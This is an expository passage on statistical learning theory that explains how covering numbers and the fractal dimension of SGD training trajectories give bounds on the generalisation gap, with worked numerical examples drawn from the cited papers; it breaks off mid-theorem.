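# Covering numbers and fractal dimension of training trajectories as bounds on generalisation

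## The generalisation gap, the set of visited parameters, and fractal dimension

A trained neural network usually does somewhat better on its training examples than on new ones. This difference is the generalisation gap, and much of statistical learning theory consists of theorems that put upper bounds on it. The classical bounds grow with the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and are useless for large networks. Since 2020, a fairly small group of researchers has tried to replace the parameter count in these bounds with the size of the set of weight values that a network passes through during training. This set is thin, and they measure its size by its covering numbers or its fractal dimension.

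### Risk, gap and stochastic gradient descent

Let $w$ be the vector of all $d$ weights of a network, and let $z$ be one example, such as an image together with its label. The loss $\ell(w,z)$ is a number that is large when the network with weights $w$ does badly on $z$. Examples follow an unknown probability distribution $\mu$, and the training set $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from it. The population risk $R(w)$ is the expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk $\hat R_S(w)$ is the average loss on the training set:

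$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\,[\ell(w,z)],\qquad \hat R_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,z_i).$$

The generalisation gap at $w$ is $R(w)-\hat R_S(w)$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, a network with perfect training accuracy and 86% accuracy on new data has a gap of 0.14. If we fixed $w$ before seeing any data, the gap would typically be within about $1/\sqrt n$ of zero, because the empirical risk would be an average of $n$ independent losses with expectation $R(w)$. But training uses $S$ to choose a $w$ with low empirical risk, so the empirical risk at that $w$ tends to underestimate the population risk.

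The loss in the gap can differ from the loss that training minimises. *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues, 2020) distinguished the two at the start of this line of work. Many of the later theorems assume a bounded loss, so the distinction lets them be applied to the zero-one error even when training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is unbounded.

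The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). From a starting vector $w_0$ it repeats the update

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in\Omega_k}\nabla\ell(w_k,z_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Omega_k$ is a mini-batch, a random selection of $b$ of the $n$ training examples. Each $w_k$ is an iterate. Averaged over all possible mini-batches, the step is exactly a step down the gradient of the empirical risk; any one mini-batch gives that gradient plus an error of mean zero, and this error is the gradient noise. As Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, stress, the choice of mini-batches is the only source of randomness in the updates: given the data and the starting point, the list of mini-batches determines the whole run. With $b=n$ the noise disappears. With small batches and a constant step size it generally persists,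 and the iterates go on moving about instead of converging to a point.

### Why counting parameters fails

The traditional estimate of the generalisation gap is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions* (Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli, 2023) describes as accepted wisdom.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Here $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 5.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 5.7 on the gap rules out nothing, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 165 million images. In fact, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images without the usual measures against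 overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level. The gap was therefore 0.14 with the original labels and 0.90 with random ones. Since $d$ and $n$ were the same in both runs, no formula that depends only on $d$ and $n$ can be close to the actual gap in both.

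The ratio of parameters to training examples is also unfavourable for language models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that a classical bound has to treat a whole document as one example, because the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) are not independent, and that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The ratio is much better per token, about one parameter to twenty tokens when a developer divides a fixed computing budget optimally between model size and data. To use that ratio, however, Finzi and colleagues needed an inequality for dependent sequences, and they bound a different gap, which concerns the expected loss on each token given the actual text before it.

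A bound such as $\sqrt{d/n}$, which depends only on $d$ and $n$, has to hold for every $w$ at once. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) attribute the bound's failure to models in the full parameter space that simply memorise noise. A network flexible enough to fit any labels can presumably also fit the correct labels on the training set and wrong labels on a great many other images. The bound has to cover those weights too, even if training on $S$ would never produce them.

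### Bounding the gap over the trajectory

The remedy is to ask for less. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, define the trajectory as the set of iterates between two times,

$$W_S=\{w_k : t_0\le k\le T\},$$

where $t_0$ is roughly the moment at which training comes near a local minimum and $T$ is the end of the run. The order of the iterates plays no part. The quantity to bound is the worst-case gap, $\sup_{w\in W_S}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)$. This is still a worst case, but only over weights that the run visited, so it covers the final network and also any checkpoint after $t_0$ that somebody might prefer to keep. Other works use related sets in the same role, for instance the path of a continuous-time model of training, or the collection of end points that one gets from many different starting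 points.

The trajectory also depends on the labels. The same network trained on random labels ends up at different weights, and may well take a rougher route to them, so a bound based on $W_S$ could differ between the two runs of Zhang and colleagues. However, the standard theorems require a set fixed in advance, and $W_S$ depends on the same data that enter the empirical risk, so the bounds need an extra term to account for this dependence.

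Nearly all of them then have the same shape. With probability at least $1-\zeta$,

$$\sup_{w\in W_S}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of }W_S\;+\;\text{data dependence}\;+\;\log(1/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

The gap anywhere on the trajectory is at most about the square root of a sum divided by $n$, the number of training examples. The sum has three terms: the complexity of the trajectory, the data-dependence term and the logarithm of one over the failure probability. The sign $\lesssim$ hides constants such as the range of the loss and, in some versions, a factor logarithmic in $n$. Leroux and colleagues call this the template inequality and organise their survey around it.

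If we ignore the hidden constants, the numerator would have to be about 1,000 for the bound to equal the observed CIFAR-10 gap of 0.14, and about 41,000 for it to equal the gap of 0.90 with random labels. The network has 1.65 million parameters. A failure probability of 1% adds only 4.6 to the numerator, so the bound's usefulness depends on whether the other two terms can be small enough to give these totals and whether they rise and fall with the gap from one run to the next.

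Şimşekli and colleagues worked with continuous-time paths. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2021) then analysed the discrete updates of SGD itself. Dupuis and colleagues introduced a distance based on the loss, and Andreeva and colleagues studied finite lists of iterates. The most recent papers are *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025), on the data-dependence term, and a 2026 paper by Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, on training that never converges.

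### Covering numbers and box dimension

A basic measure of the complexity of a bounded set $A \subset \mathbb{R}^d$ is its covering number $N_\delta(A)$, the smallest number of balls of radius $\delta>0$ whose union contains $A$. This is roughly the number of points in $A$ that are distinct at resolution $\delta$. If the loss changes little within each ball, then bounding the generalisation gap at the centres nearly bounds it throughout $A$, and the resulting bound depends on the logarithm of $N_\delta(A)$.

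The covering number of a cube of side 1 in $\mathbb{R}^d$ grows like $\delta^{-d}$ as $\delta$ shrinks, so its logarithm grows like $d\log(1/\delta)$. This is one way the parameter count enters the classical bounds. A smooth curve of length 1 can be covered by about $1/(2\delta)$ balls, whatever the value of $d$. With $\delta=0.01$ and $d$ equal to the 1.65 million parameters of the small Inception network, the logarithm of the covering number is above 7.5 million for the cube and below 4 for the curve.

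The path of a noisy algorithm is rougher than a smooth curve and may still be far smaller than a cube. The box dimension, also called the Minkowski dimension, places such sets on a scale:

$$\dim_B A=\lim_{\delta\to0}\frac{\log N_\delta(A)}{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

When the ratio has no limit, its limit superior is called the upper box dimension. *An invitation to dimension interpolation* (Fraser, 2026) describes it equivalently as the infimum of the exponents $s$ for which $N_\delta(A)\le C\delta^{-s}$ with some constant $C$. A segment has dimension 1, a filled square has dimension 2, and a cube in $\mathbb{R}^d$ has dimension $d$.

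Some authors take $\delta$ to be the radius of the balls, others take it to be the diameter, and some count grid cells instead. Falconer (2003), in *Alternative definitions of dimension*, lists five ways of counting and shows that they all give the same dimension. They change the count or the scale by at most constant factors, which drop out when we divide the logarithm of the count by $\log(1/\delta)$ and let $\delta$ go to zero. For the same reason, a segment is one-dimensional no matter how long it is. This invariance is useful in geometry but only partly helpful in learning theory, because two trajectories with the same dimension can have very different covering numbers at any resolution that matters in practice.

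The usual example of a fractional value is the middle-third Cantor set. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and delete its open middle third, then delete the middle third of each of the two pieces that remain, and so on forever; the Cantor set is whatever survives. After $k$ rounds there are $2^k$ intervals, each of length $3^{-k}$, and together they cover the set. No cover by shorter pieces can use fewer. Neighbouring intervals are at least $3^{-k}$ apart, so a piece shorter than $3^{-k}$ meets only one of them, and every one of them contains points of the set. The count at scale $3^{-k}$ is therefore $2^k$, up to a constant factor at most, and

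$$\dim_B=\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{\log 2^k}{\log 3^k}=\frac{\log 2}{\log 3}\approx 0.63.$$

At $k=10$, for instance, 1,024 pieces of length 1/59,049 cover the set, while the full interval would need 59,049. Camuto and colleagues give a toy problem, with one weight and two training examples, in which SGD with step size 2/3 settles on exactly this set.

### Hausdorff dimension, and sets on which the two disagree

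The balls in a covering number all have the same radius, but the Hausdorff dimension allows covers by pieces of different sizes. Counting the pieces would ignore their sizes, so we give each piece $U_i$ the weight $(\operatorname{diam}U_i)^s$, for some trial exponent $s$, and add up the weights. The Hausdorff dimension $\dim_H A$ is the infimum of the exponents $s$ for which $A$ has covers of arbitrarily small total weight. Covers by equal balls are still allowed, so the Hausdorff dimension of a bounded set is never larger than its box dimension. The two are equal for the Cantor set.

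They can also disagree, and on a very simple set: $\{0,1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac14,\dots\}$. Number its points 1, 2, 3 and so on in any order, and cover point number $k$ with an interval of length $2^{-k}\varepsilon$. For any $s>0$ the total price is

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\bigl(2^{-k}\varepsilon\bigr)^s=\frac{\varepsilon^s}{2^s-1},$$

which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. So the Hausdorff dimension is 0, and the same argument works for every set whose points one can number in a list.

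The result is different when the intervals must have equal length. Let the length be $\delta=1/10{,}000$. The points $1,\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac1{100}$ are all more than $\delta$ apart, so covering them takes 100 intervals. The infinitely many remaining points lie between 0 and 1/100, and another 100 intervals cover that range. In general, the number of intervals needed is between about $\delta^{-1/2}$ and $2\delta^{-1/2}$, so the box dimension is ½. Falconer remarks that nobody would regard this set as a fractal.

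A covering argument works at one resolution at a time, so it leads naturally to the box dimension. Şimşekli and colleagues state their result for the Hausdorff dimension, so they must assume that the two dimensions coincide, as Camuto and colleagues note.

A more practical difficulty is that a real training run is a finite list of weight vectors, and every finite set has box and Hausdorff dimension 0. If $A$ has $m$ points, then $m$ balls cover it at every radius, so $\log N_\delta(A)$ never exceeds $\log m$, while $\log(1/\delta)$ grows without limit as $\delta \to 0$. The run's dimension is therefore 0 whether the network generalises well or badly, and Andreeva and colleagues conclude that the dimension-based bounds do not apply to it.

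Physical objects raise the same problem, but people still measure their dimensions. Falconer gives the example of the coastline of Britain, which has a dimension of about 1.2 when estimated from the slope of a plot of measurements at scales between 20 metres and 200 kilometres, although the power law could not continue down to the size of atoms. Similarly, anyone who reports a positive dimension for a recorded training run has measured growth over a limited range of scales or sample sizes, and is assuming that an idealised infinite trajectory would continue in the same way.

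## How a covering number becomes a bound on the gap

Suppose we choose a set $W$ of weight vectors before drawing the training examples. We can then bound the worst-case gap over $W$ using only a concentration inequality, a union bound and a limit on how fast the loss can change. Training produces a trajectory from the data, so a trajectory is not such a set. But nearly all the bounds for trajectories reuse these steps, and the dimension enters at the last step.

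### From one weight vector to infinitely many

Assume that the loss always lies between 0 and $B$ and that it is $L$-Lipschitz in the weights, which means that for every example $z$

$$|\ell(w,z)-\ell(w',z)|\le L\,\|w-w'\|.$$

For a single fixed $w$, the empirical risk averages $n$ independent losses, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it strays far from its expectation $R(w)$:

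$$P\bigl(|\hat R_S(w)-R(w)|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{B^2}\right).$$

With $B=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this probability is at most about one in 11,000.

Now take $N$ fixed weight vectors. The probability that at least one of them has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most the sum of the $N$ separate probabilities (this is the union bound), so it is at most $2N\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2)$. If we set this equal to a failure probability $\gamma$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we find that with probability at least $1-\gamma$ all $N$ gaps are at most

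$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N)+\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

The number of vectors appears only inside a logarithm. A thousand times as many vectors add just 6.9 to the numerator.

An infinite set needs one more step. Cover $W$ by $N_\delta(W)$ balls of radius $\delta$ and apply the last bound to their centres. Every $w$ in $W$ lies within $\delta$ of some centre $w'$. Both risks are averages of losses, so neither can change by more than $L\delta$ between $w$ and $w'$, and the gap can change by at most $2L\delta$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

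$$\sup_{w\in W}|\hat R_S(w)-R(w)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N_\delta(W))+\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}+2L\delta.$$

A smaller $\delta$ reduces the error between centres but requires more of them. The bound depends on the number of centres only through its logarithm, so adding centres increases it slowly. We can therefore shrink $\delta$ until the error between centres is about $1/\sqrt n$, the size of the random fluctuation at a single point. Setting $\delta=1/(L\sqrt n)$ makes the last term $2/\sqrt n$. For $L=10$ and $n=50{,}000$, the radius is about 1/2,236 and the last term is about 0.009.

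So far the bound contains a covering number but no dimension. The definition of the upper box dimension implies that, for any slack $\epsilon>0$, $\log N_\delta(W)$ is at most $(\dim_B W+\epsilon)\log(1/\delta)$ once $\delta$ is small enough. Şimşekli and colleagues set $\epsilon=\dim_B W$. With the chosen $\delta$, this gives $\log N_\delta(W)\le \dim_B W\cdot\log(nL^2)$ for all sufficiently large $n$. They then enlarge the coefficients under the square root to absorb the leftover constants. Because $\epsilon$ must be positive, this step does not work for a finite set, which has dimension 0.

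### The first theorem, with numbers in it

The result is Theorem 1 of Şimşekli and colleagues. For sufficiently large $n$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\sup_{w\in W_S}|\hat R_S(w)-R(w)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{2d_H\log(nL^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

Here $d_H$ is an upper limit on the Hausdorff dimension of the trajectory that holds for every possible training set.

The left side concerns the trajectory $W_S$, which depends on the training set, but the derivation needed a fixed set. The proof therefore uses a larger set $W$, the union of the trajectories from every possible training set, with the algorithm's random choices held fixed. This union does not depend on which training set we drew, so the covering argument applies to it. If there are only countably many possible examples (as with images stored in a fixed number of bits), $W$ is a union of countably many trajectories.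 The Hausdorff dimension of a countable union is the supremum of the dimensions of its parts, so the dimension of $W$ is at most $d_H$.

The covering argument, however, uses the box dimension, which can increase when countably many sets are combined. The points $0,1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ have dimension 0 individually and box dimension ½ together. Countably many curves can even pass arbitrarily close to every point of a $d$-dimensional cube, in which case their union has box dimension $d$. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that some measure on $\mathbb{R}^d$ gives every small ball of radius $r$ centred in $W$ a mass comparable to $r^s$, with the same exponent $s$ everywhere. This forces the two dimensions of $W$ to be equal. Şimşekli and colleagues describe the condition as common in fractal geometry, and it is natural for a single random path. But the theorem needs it for the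 union of the trajectories from all training sets, which is a much stronger requirement.

Let the loss bound be 1, $n=50{,}000$, $L=10$ and the failure probability 0.05. Then $\log(nL^2)$ is about 15.4. For a dimension of 1.5, the two fractions under the root are 46.3/50,000 and 3.0/50,000, and the bound on the gap is about 0.03. If we replace the dimension with 1.3 million, the parameter count of the smallest network that Şimşekli and colleagues trained, the bound is about 28, which is too large to be informative. The bound is below 1 when the dimension is below about 1,620. It equals 0.14, the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, when the dimension is about 32.

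These figures are only illustrative. The theorem holds only for $n$ above some threshold, which Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge nobody knows in advance. The threshold seems to matter here, because the formula's 0.03 is well below the measured gap of 0.14, which also came from 50,000 training images. The two numbers do not strictly contradict each other, since the measured gap uses the zero-one loss, which is not Lipschitz. However, $L$ enters the formula only through a logarithm, so with a dimension of 2, it would take an $L$ of about $10^{51}$ to raise the result to 0.14.

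A more likely explanation is that the union $W$ is too large. It includes the weights that the algorithm would produce from training sets full of wrong labels, so it presumably contains the same kind of memorising networks that make bounds over the full parameter space vacuous. The worst-case gap over such a set is large at $n=50{,}000$, whatever the dimension, so the threshold must be higher than 50,000. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Nagarajan and Kolter that even the tightest uniform bound over a fixed set may be vacuous, including when the set is chosen using the data distribution. Later theorems therefore use the trajectory itself and account for its dependence on the data.

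### What chaining does to the logarithm

The factor $\log(nL^2)$ comes from treating the centres of a very fine cover as if they were unrelated. Neighbouring centres have nearly the same loss on every example, so their gaps are nearly equal. Chaining is a standard technique that uses this similarity.

Take covers of radius $2^{-k}$ for successive whole numbers $k$, and reach each $w$ from a fixed starting point through a sequence of centres, one from each cover. Two consecutive centres are at a distance of order $2^{-k}$, so the difference between their gaps fluctuates by only about $L2^{-k}/\sqrt n$, where a whole gap would fluctuate by about $B/\sqrt n$. There are many centres at the fine scales, but each link there contributes very little. The total is of order

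$$\frac{L}{\sqrt n}\sum_k 2^{-k}\sqrt{\log N_{2^{-k}}(W)}.$$

If the covering number were at most $2^{ks}$ at every scale, the sum would converge, and the bound would contain no factor that grows with $n$. But the dimension controls the count only below some unknown scale. Şimşekli and colleagues handle the coarser scales by choosing a function $\rho(n)$ that increases to infinity, however slowly, and using the count at scale $2^{-\rho(n)}$ for all of them. For large enough $n$, this scale is fine enough for the dimension to apply. The resulting bound is

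$$cLB\,\operatorname{diam}(W)\sqrt{\frac{d_H\,\rho(n)+\log(1/\gamma)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. One may take $\rho(n)=\log\log n$, for example. So the logarithm of $n$ is avoidable, and the slowly growing factor that replaces it pays for not knowing where the limit sets in.

However, $L$ and the diameter of $W$ now multiply the whole bound. With $L=10$ and a diameter of 1, the main term is at least $10c\sqrt{d_H/n}$ when $\rho(n)\ge1$, compared with about $5.6\sqrt{d_H/n}$ in Theorem 1. Chaining improves the rate as $n$ grows, but in this example it makes the bound worse unless $c$ is below about 0.56.

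### Random signs

There is another route to a covering bound, which does not apply Hoeffding's inequality to centres fixed in advance. It goes through the Rademacher complexity of $W$ on the training set,

$$\operatorname{Rad}_S(W)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{w\in W}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(w,z_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to a fair coin flip. It is large if, for most patterns of signs, some $w$ in $W$ has high loss on the examples with a plus and low loss on those with a minus. For a single $w$ it is 0. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and $W$ can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the training set, it is ½.

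The connection with the gap comes from a second, imaginary training set $\tilde z_1,\dots,\tilde z_n$ from the same distribution. The population risk is the expected average loss on that second set, so the expected worst-case gap is at most the expectation of

$$\sup_{w\in W}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(\ell(w,\tilde z_i)-\ell(w,z_i)\bigr).$$

Since $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ have the same distribution, exchanging them changes nothing on average. We can therefore decide by a coin flip whether to exchange each pair, which puts a random sign $\sigma_i$ in front of each term. Splitting the sum into its two halves then gives at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity. Finally, replacing one training example alters the worst-case gap and the Rademacher complexity only slightly. By McDiarmid's inequality, which says that such quantities stay close to their expectations, Dupuis and colleagues obtain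 with probability at least $1-2\eta$

$$\sup_{w\in W}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\le 2\operatorname{Rad}_S(W)+3B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Leroux and colleagues give a version whose last term is half as large.

For $N$ weight vectors, Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity by $B\sqrt{2\log N/n}$, so the logarithm of a count appears again. The Rademacher complexity depends only on the losses on the $n$ training examples, so a cover needs to be accurate only on those examples. The argument can therefore avoid the Lipschitz constant.

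### Measuring distance by the loss

Lipschitz constants are a problem for neural networks. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, there is usually no finite $L$. On bounded sets of weights $L$ is finite, but Dupuis and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Herrera and others that for fully connected networks it is typically polynomial in the width and exponential in the depth.

The formula in Theorem 1 depends on $L$ only through $\log L$, so it gives about 0.08 even with $L=10^{20}$ and a dimension of 1.5. However, the radius $\delta=1/(L\sqrt n)$ is then about $4.5\times10^{-23}$, whereas single-precision numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart. The formula would then depend on details of an idealised path that are too fine for the computer to represent.

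The Euclidean distance also has little to do with what a network computes. If we swap two hidden units together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the weight vector may move a long way, but the network gives the same output on every input. Dupuis and colleagues replace the Euclidean distance with the loss-based distance

$$\rho_S(w,w')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w',z_i)|,$$

the average absolute difference between the losses of $w$ and $w'$ on the training examples. Strictly speaking, it is only a pseudo-metric, because two different weight vectors can be at distance 0, as in the example of the swapped units. Covering numbers and the box dimension keep their definitions, with balls in $\rho_S$ instead of Euclidean balls.

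This distance fits the Rademacher argument exactly. If $\rho_S(w,w')\le\delta$, then the signed average $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\ell(w,z_i)$ differs from the one for $w'$ by at most $\delta$, whatever the signs. It follows that

$$\operatorname{Rad}_S(W)\le\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{2\log N^{\rho_S}_\delta(W)}{n}}.$$

This inequality holds for every $\delta$ at once without increasing the failure probability, so one may choose the best $\delta$ after seeing the data. It involves no Lipschitz constant or threshold.

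To obtain a dimension, Dupuis and colleagues again pass to small $\delta$. Write $d(S)$ for the upper box dimension of the fixed set $W$ under $\rho_S$. Their theorem assumes only that the loss is continuous and bounded by $B$. For all positive $\epsilon$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ and every $n$ there is a threshold $\delta_0>0$ such that, with probability at least $1-2\eta-\gamma$, every $\delta<\delta_0$ satisfies

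$$\sup_{w\in W}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\le 2\delta+4B\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac94\log(1/\eta)+(\epsilon+d(S))\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The extra failure probability $\gamma$ appears because the distance depends on the random training set, so the covering numbers may approach their limiting growth more slowly for some training sets than for others. Egoroff's theorem gives a single threshold that works for all training sets outside a collection of probability at most $\gamma$.

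If we could take $\delta=1/\sqrt n$, then with $B=1$, $n=50{,}000$, a dimension of 1.5, $\eta=0.02$, $\gamma=0.01$ and negligible $\epsilon$, the bound would be about 0.08, this time without any $L$. But the threshold may depend on $n$, because the distance changes with the number of examples, so $1/\sqrt n$ is not guaranteed to be below it. Dupuis and colleagues note that this choice is valid for large $n$ if we assume that the convergence is uniform in $n$. Leroux and colleagues make an assumption of this kind in their survey to pass from covering numbers to dimensions.

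The older Euclidean setting is a special case. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, then $\rho_S(w,w')\le L\|w-w'\|$, so a Euclidean ball of radius $\delta/L$ fits inside a loss-based ball of radius $\delta$. The loss-based covering number at radius $\delta$ is therefore at most the Euclidean covering number at radius $\delta/L$, and the loss-based dimension is at most the Euclidean dimension. Using the Euclidean covering number in the proof gives a bound like that of Şimşekli and colleagues, up to constants.

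### A bound from below

An upper bound cannot tell us whether a large covering number actually does any harm. For a fixed set, Dupuis and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, for every $\delta>0$,

$$\sup_{w\in W}|R(w)-\hat R_S(w)|\ge\frac c4\sqrt{\frac{\delta^2\log N_\delta^{\rho_S}(W)}{n\log n}}-B\sqrt{\frac{\log2+9\log(1/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

The proof reverses the Rademacher argument, using the fact that a large Rademacher complexity forces a large expected gap somewhere in $W$. Replacing the random signs with independent Gaussian variables changes the complexity by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. By Sudakov's theorem, a Gaussian process indexed by many well-separated points has a large expected maximum, at least $c\delta\sqrt{\log N_\delta}$ for an absolute constant $c$.

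So if a fixed set contains enough weight vectors whose losses really differ, some of them must have a large gap. Within severe limits, then, the covering number measures real risk as well as being convenient for the proof. The lower bound has a factor $\delta$ that the upper bound lacks, which makes it weak at fine resolution, and the subtracted term can make its right side negative.

The version with a dimension replaces $\log N_\delta$ by half the lower box dimension times $\log(1/\delta)$, again for $\delta$ below an unknown threshold. Since $\delta^2\log(1/\delta)$ goes to 0 with $\delta$, the first term vanishes in the limit that defines the dimension. Even at the most favourable $\delta$, with $B=1$, $n=50{,}000$, $\zeta=0.05$ and $c=1$ (its largest possible value), the right side is positive only if the dimension is above about 52,000. The dimension cannot be that large, because $\rho_S$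 compares lists of $n$ losses, and a set of such lists has dimension at most $n$. Dupuis and colleagues present the theorem as a first step and consider the covering-number version more interesting.

### Does the dimension measure complexity?

The dimension matters because the proof has to control only one weight vector per ball, and the dimension determines how fast the number of balls grows as the radius shrinks. If the count is $\delta^{-s}$, where $s$ is the dimension, then at resolution 1/2,236 a set of dimension 1.5 contains about 106,000 distinguishable predictors and a set of dimension 2.5 contains about 236 million.

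But the bound uses the count at one finite resolution, while the dimension is a limit, and the two can differ widely. Under the zero-one loss, for example, the loss-based distance treats each weight vector as a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and there are at most $2^n$ such strings. Two different strings are at least $1/n$ apart, so for $\delta<1/n$ the covering number is the number of strings that occur. This number stays fixed as $\delta$ shrinks while $\log(1/\delta)$ keeps growing, so the dimension is 0. This holds both for a set with a single predictor and for a set that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the training data. For the second set, the logarithm of the count is $n\log2$, or about 34,700 for 50,000 examples, and the covering bound is useless.

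The theorem of Dupuis and colleagues does not formally cover this loss, which is not continuous. If we apply its formula anyway, the bound is above 3, because the proof requires $\log N_\delta\le\epsilon\log(1/\delta)$, which makes $\epsilon\log(1/\delta)$ at least $n\log2$. In practice, Dupuis and colleagues compute the dimension with the cross-entropy loss and compare it with the gap in accuracy. This dimension may well be a good predictor of the gap, but it is not the quantity in the theorem, which uses the same bounded loss to define both the distance and the gap.

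The dimension formula can also be far too pessimistic. A cube in 1.3 million dimensions whose diameter is below 1/2,236 fits into a single ball. With the constants used above, its covering bound is about 0.015, while the dimension formula gives 28.

Size matters in less extreme cases too. If we enlarge a set by a factor $c$, its new covering number at resolution $\delta$ equals its old one at $\delta/c$, and its dimension stays the same. Suppose a set of dimension 1.5 has covering number $\delta^{-1.5}$, and we make one copy a thousand times smaller and another a thousand times larger. At resolution 1/2,236, the small copy needs three or four balls and the large one needs more than three billion. Theorem 1 gives 0.03 for both, while the covering bound gives 0.016 for the small copy and 0.025 for the large one. This difference is modest for a factor of a million in size because the covering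 bound depends on the logarithm of the covering number. For dimension 30, the covering bound gives about 0.03 and 0.08.

The unknown threshold on $n$ also depends on the size of the set. A straight segment of length $\Lambda$ needs about $\Lambda/(2\delta)$ balls, and the proof of Theorem 1 requires this number to be at most $\delta^{-2}$. With $\delta=1/(L\sqrt n)$, the condition becomes $n\ge(\Lambda/2L)^2$. For $L=10$, a segment of length 1,000 needs 2,500 examples and one of length 10,000 needs 250,000, although both have dimension 1. Nobody has such a formula for the trajectory of a network.

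The covering number at the working resolution is therefore a better measure of the set's complexity than the dimension. The dimension can be used instead when the covering number follows a power law down to that resolution, with a constant that varies little between runs. Otherwise, the trajectory with the lower dimension does not necessarily contain fewer distinguishable predictors.

We hardly need the covering number for a recorded run. A list of 5,000 weight vectors fixed before the data are drawn has at most 5,000 centres, and with 50,000 examples the plain union bound puts every gap below about 0.011, at 95% confidence and with no Lipschitz assumption. A million vectors would raise this only to 0.013. Yet the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels ended with a gap of 0.90. Training selected the weight vectors using the same examples on which we measure the loss, and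 this can explain a gap that large, whereas the number of vectors cannot. This dependence on the data also breaks the argument with random signs, because exchanging a training example for a new one changes the trajectory.

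## The price of a set that depends on the data

The covering argument can fail badly when the weights depend on the training data. Suppose there are one million labelled images, all equally likely, and we draw 50,000 of them with replacement as the training set. An algorithm returns a predictor that labels every image in the training set correctly and every other image incorrectly. The training set contains about 48,800 different images, so the predictor is wrong on about 95% of new draws. Its training error is zero, so its generalisation gap is about 0.95.

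The trajectory here is a single point, so its dimension and its Rademacher complexity are both 0. If we applied the union bound to this one predictor, with a failure probability of 5%, we would conclude that the gap is at most 0.006.

The mistake is in the number of predictors counted. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a predictor fixed in advance, but here we can fix only the list of candidates, which has one predictor for every set of at most 50,000 images. The logarithm of the number of candidates is about 198,500, and a union bound over all of them gives 1.41, which is correct but useless. The union over all training sets in Theorem 1 of Şimşekli and colleagues has the same weakness. The later theorems count only the balls needed to cover the actual trajectory, but each adds its own term for data dependence.

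### The coupling constant

The first such term is in Theorem 2 of Şimşekli and colleagues. Lay a fixed grid of balls of radius $\delta$ over the weight space. Let $E$ be any event that concerns the empirical risks, and $F$ any event that concerns which of the balls the trajectory meets. The theorem assumes that there is a constant $M\ge1$ such that always

$$P(E\cap F)\le M\,P(E)\,P(F).$$

If the trajectory were independent of the data, $M$ would be 1. Statisticians call this kind of condition $\psi$-mixing and use it to prove limit theorems for weakly dependent variables.

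In outline, the condition repairs the union bound as follows. For one grid centre $w$, let $E$ be the event that the gap at $w$ is at least $\varepsilon$ and $F$ the event that the trajectory comes within $\delta$ of $w$. The probability that both happen is at most $M\,P(F)$ times Hoeffding's bound for a fixed $w$. Summing over all centres, we find that some visited centre has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most

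$$2M\;\mathbb{E}[N]\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{B^2}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of balls that the trajectory meets. The sum now contains the average count for one trajectory instead of the count for all trajectories together. The data dependence adds $\log M$ to the logarithm of that count.

The theorem states that, for sufficiently large $n$ and with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

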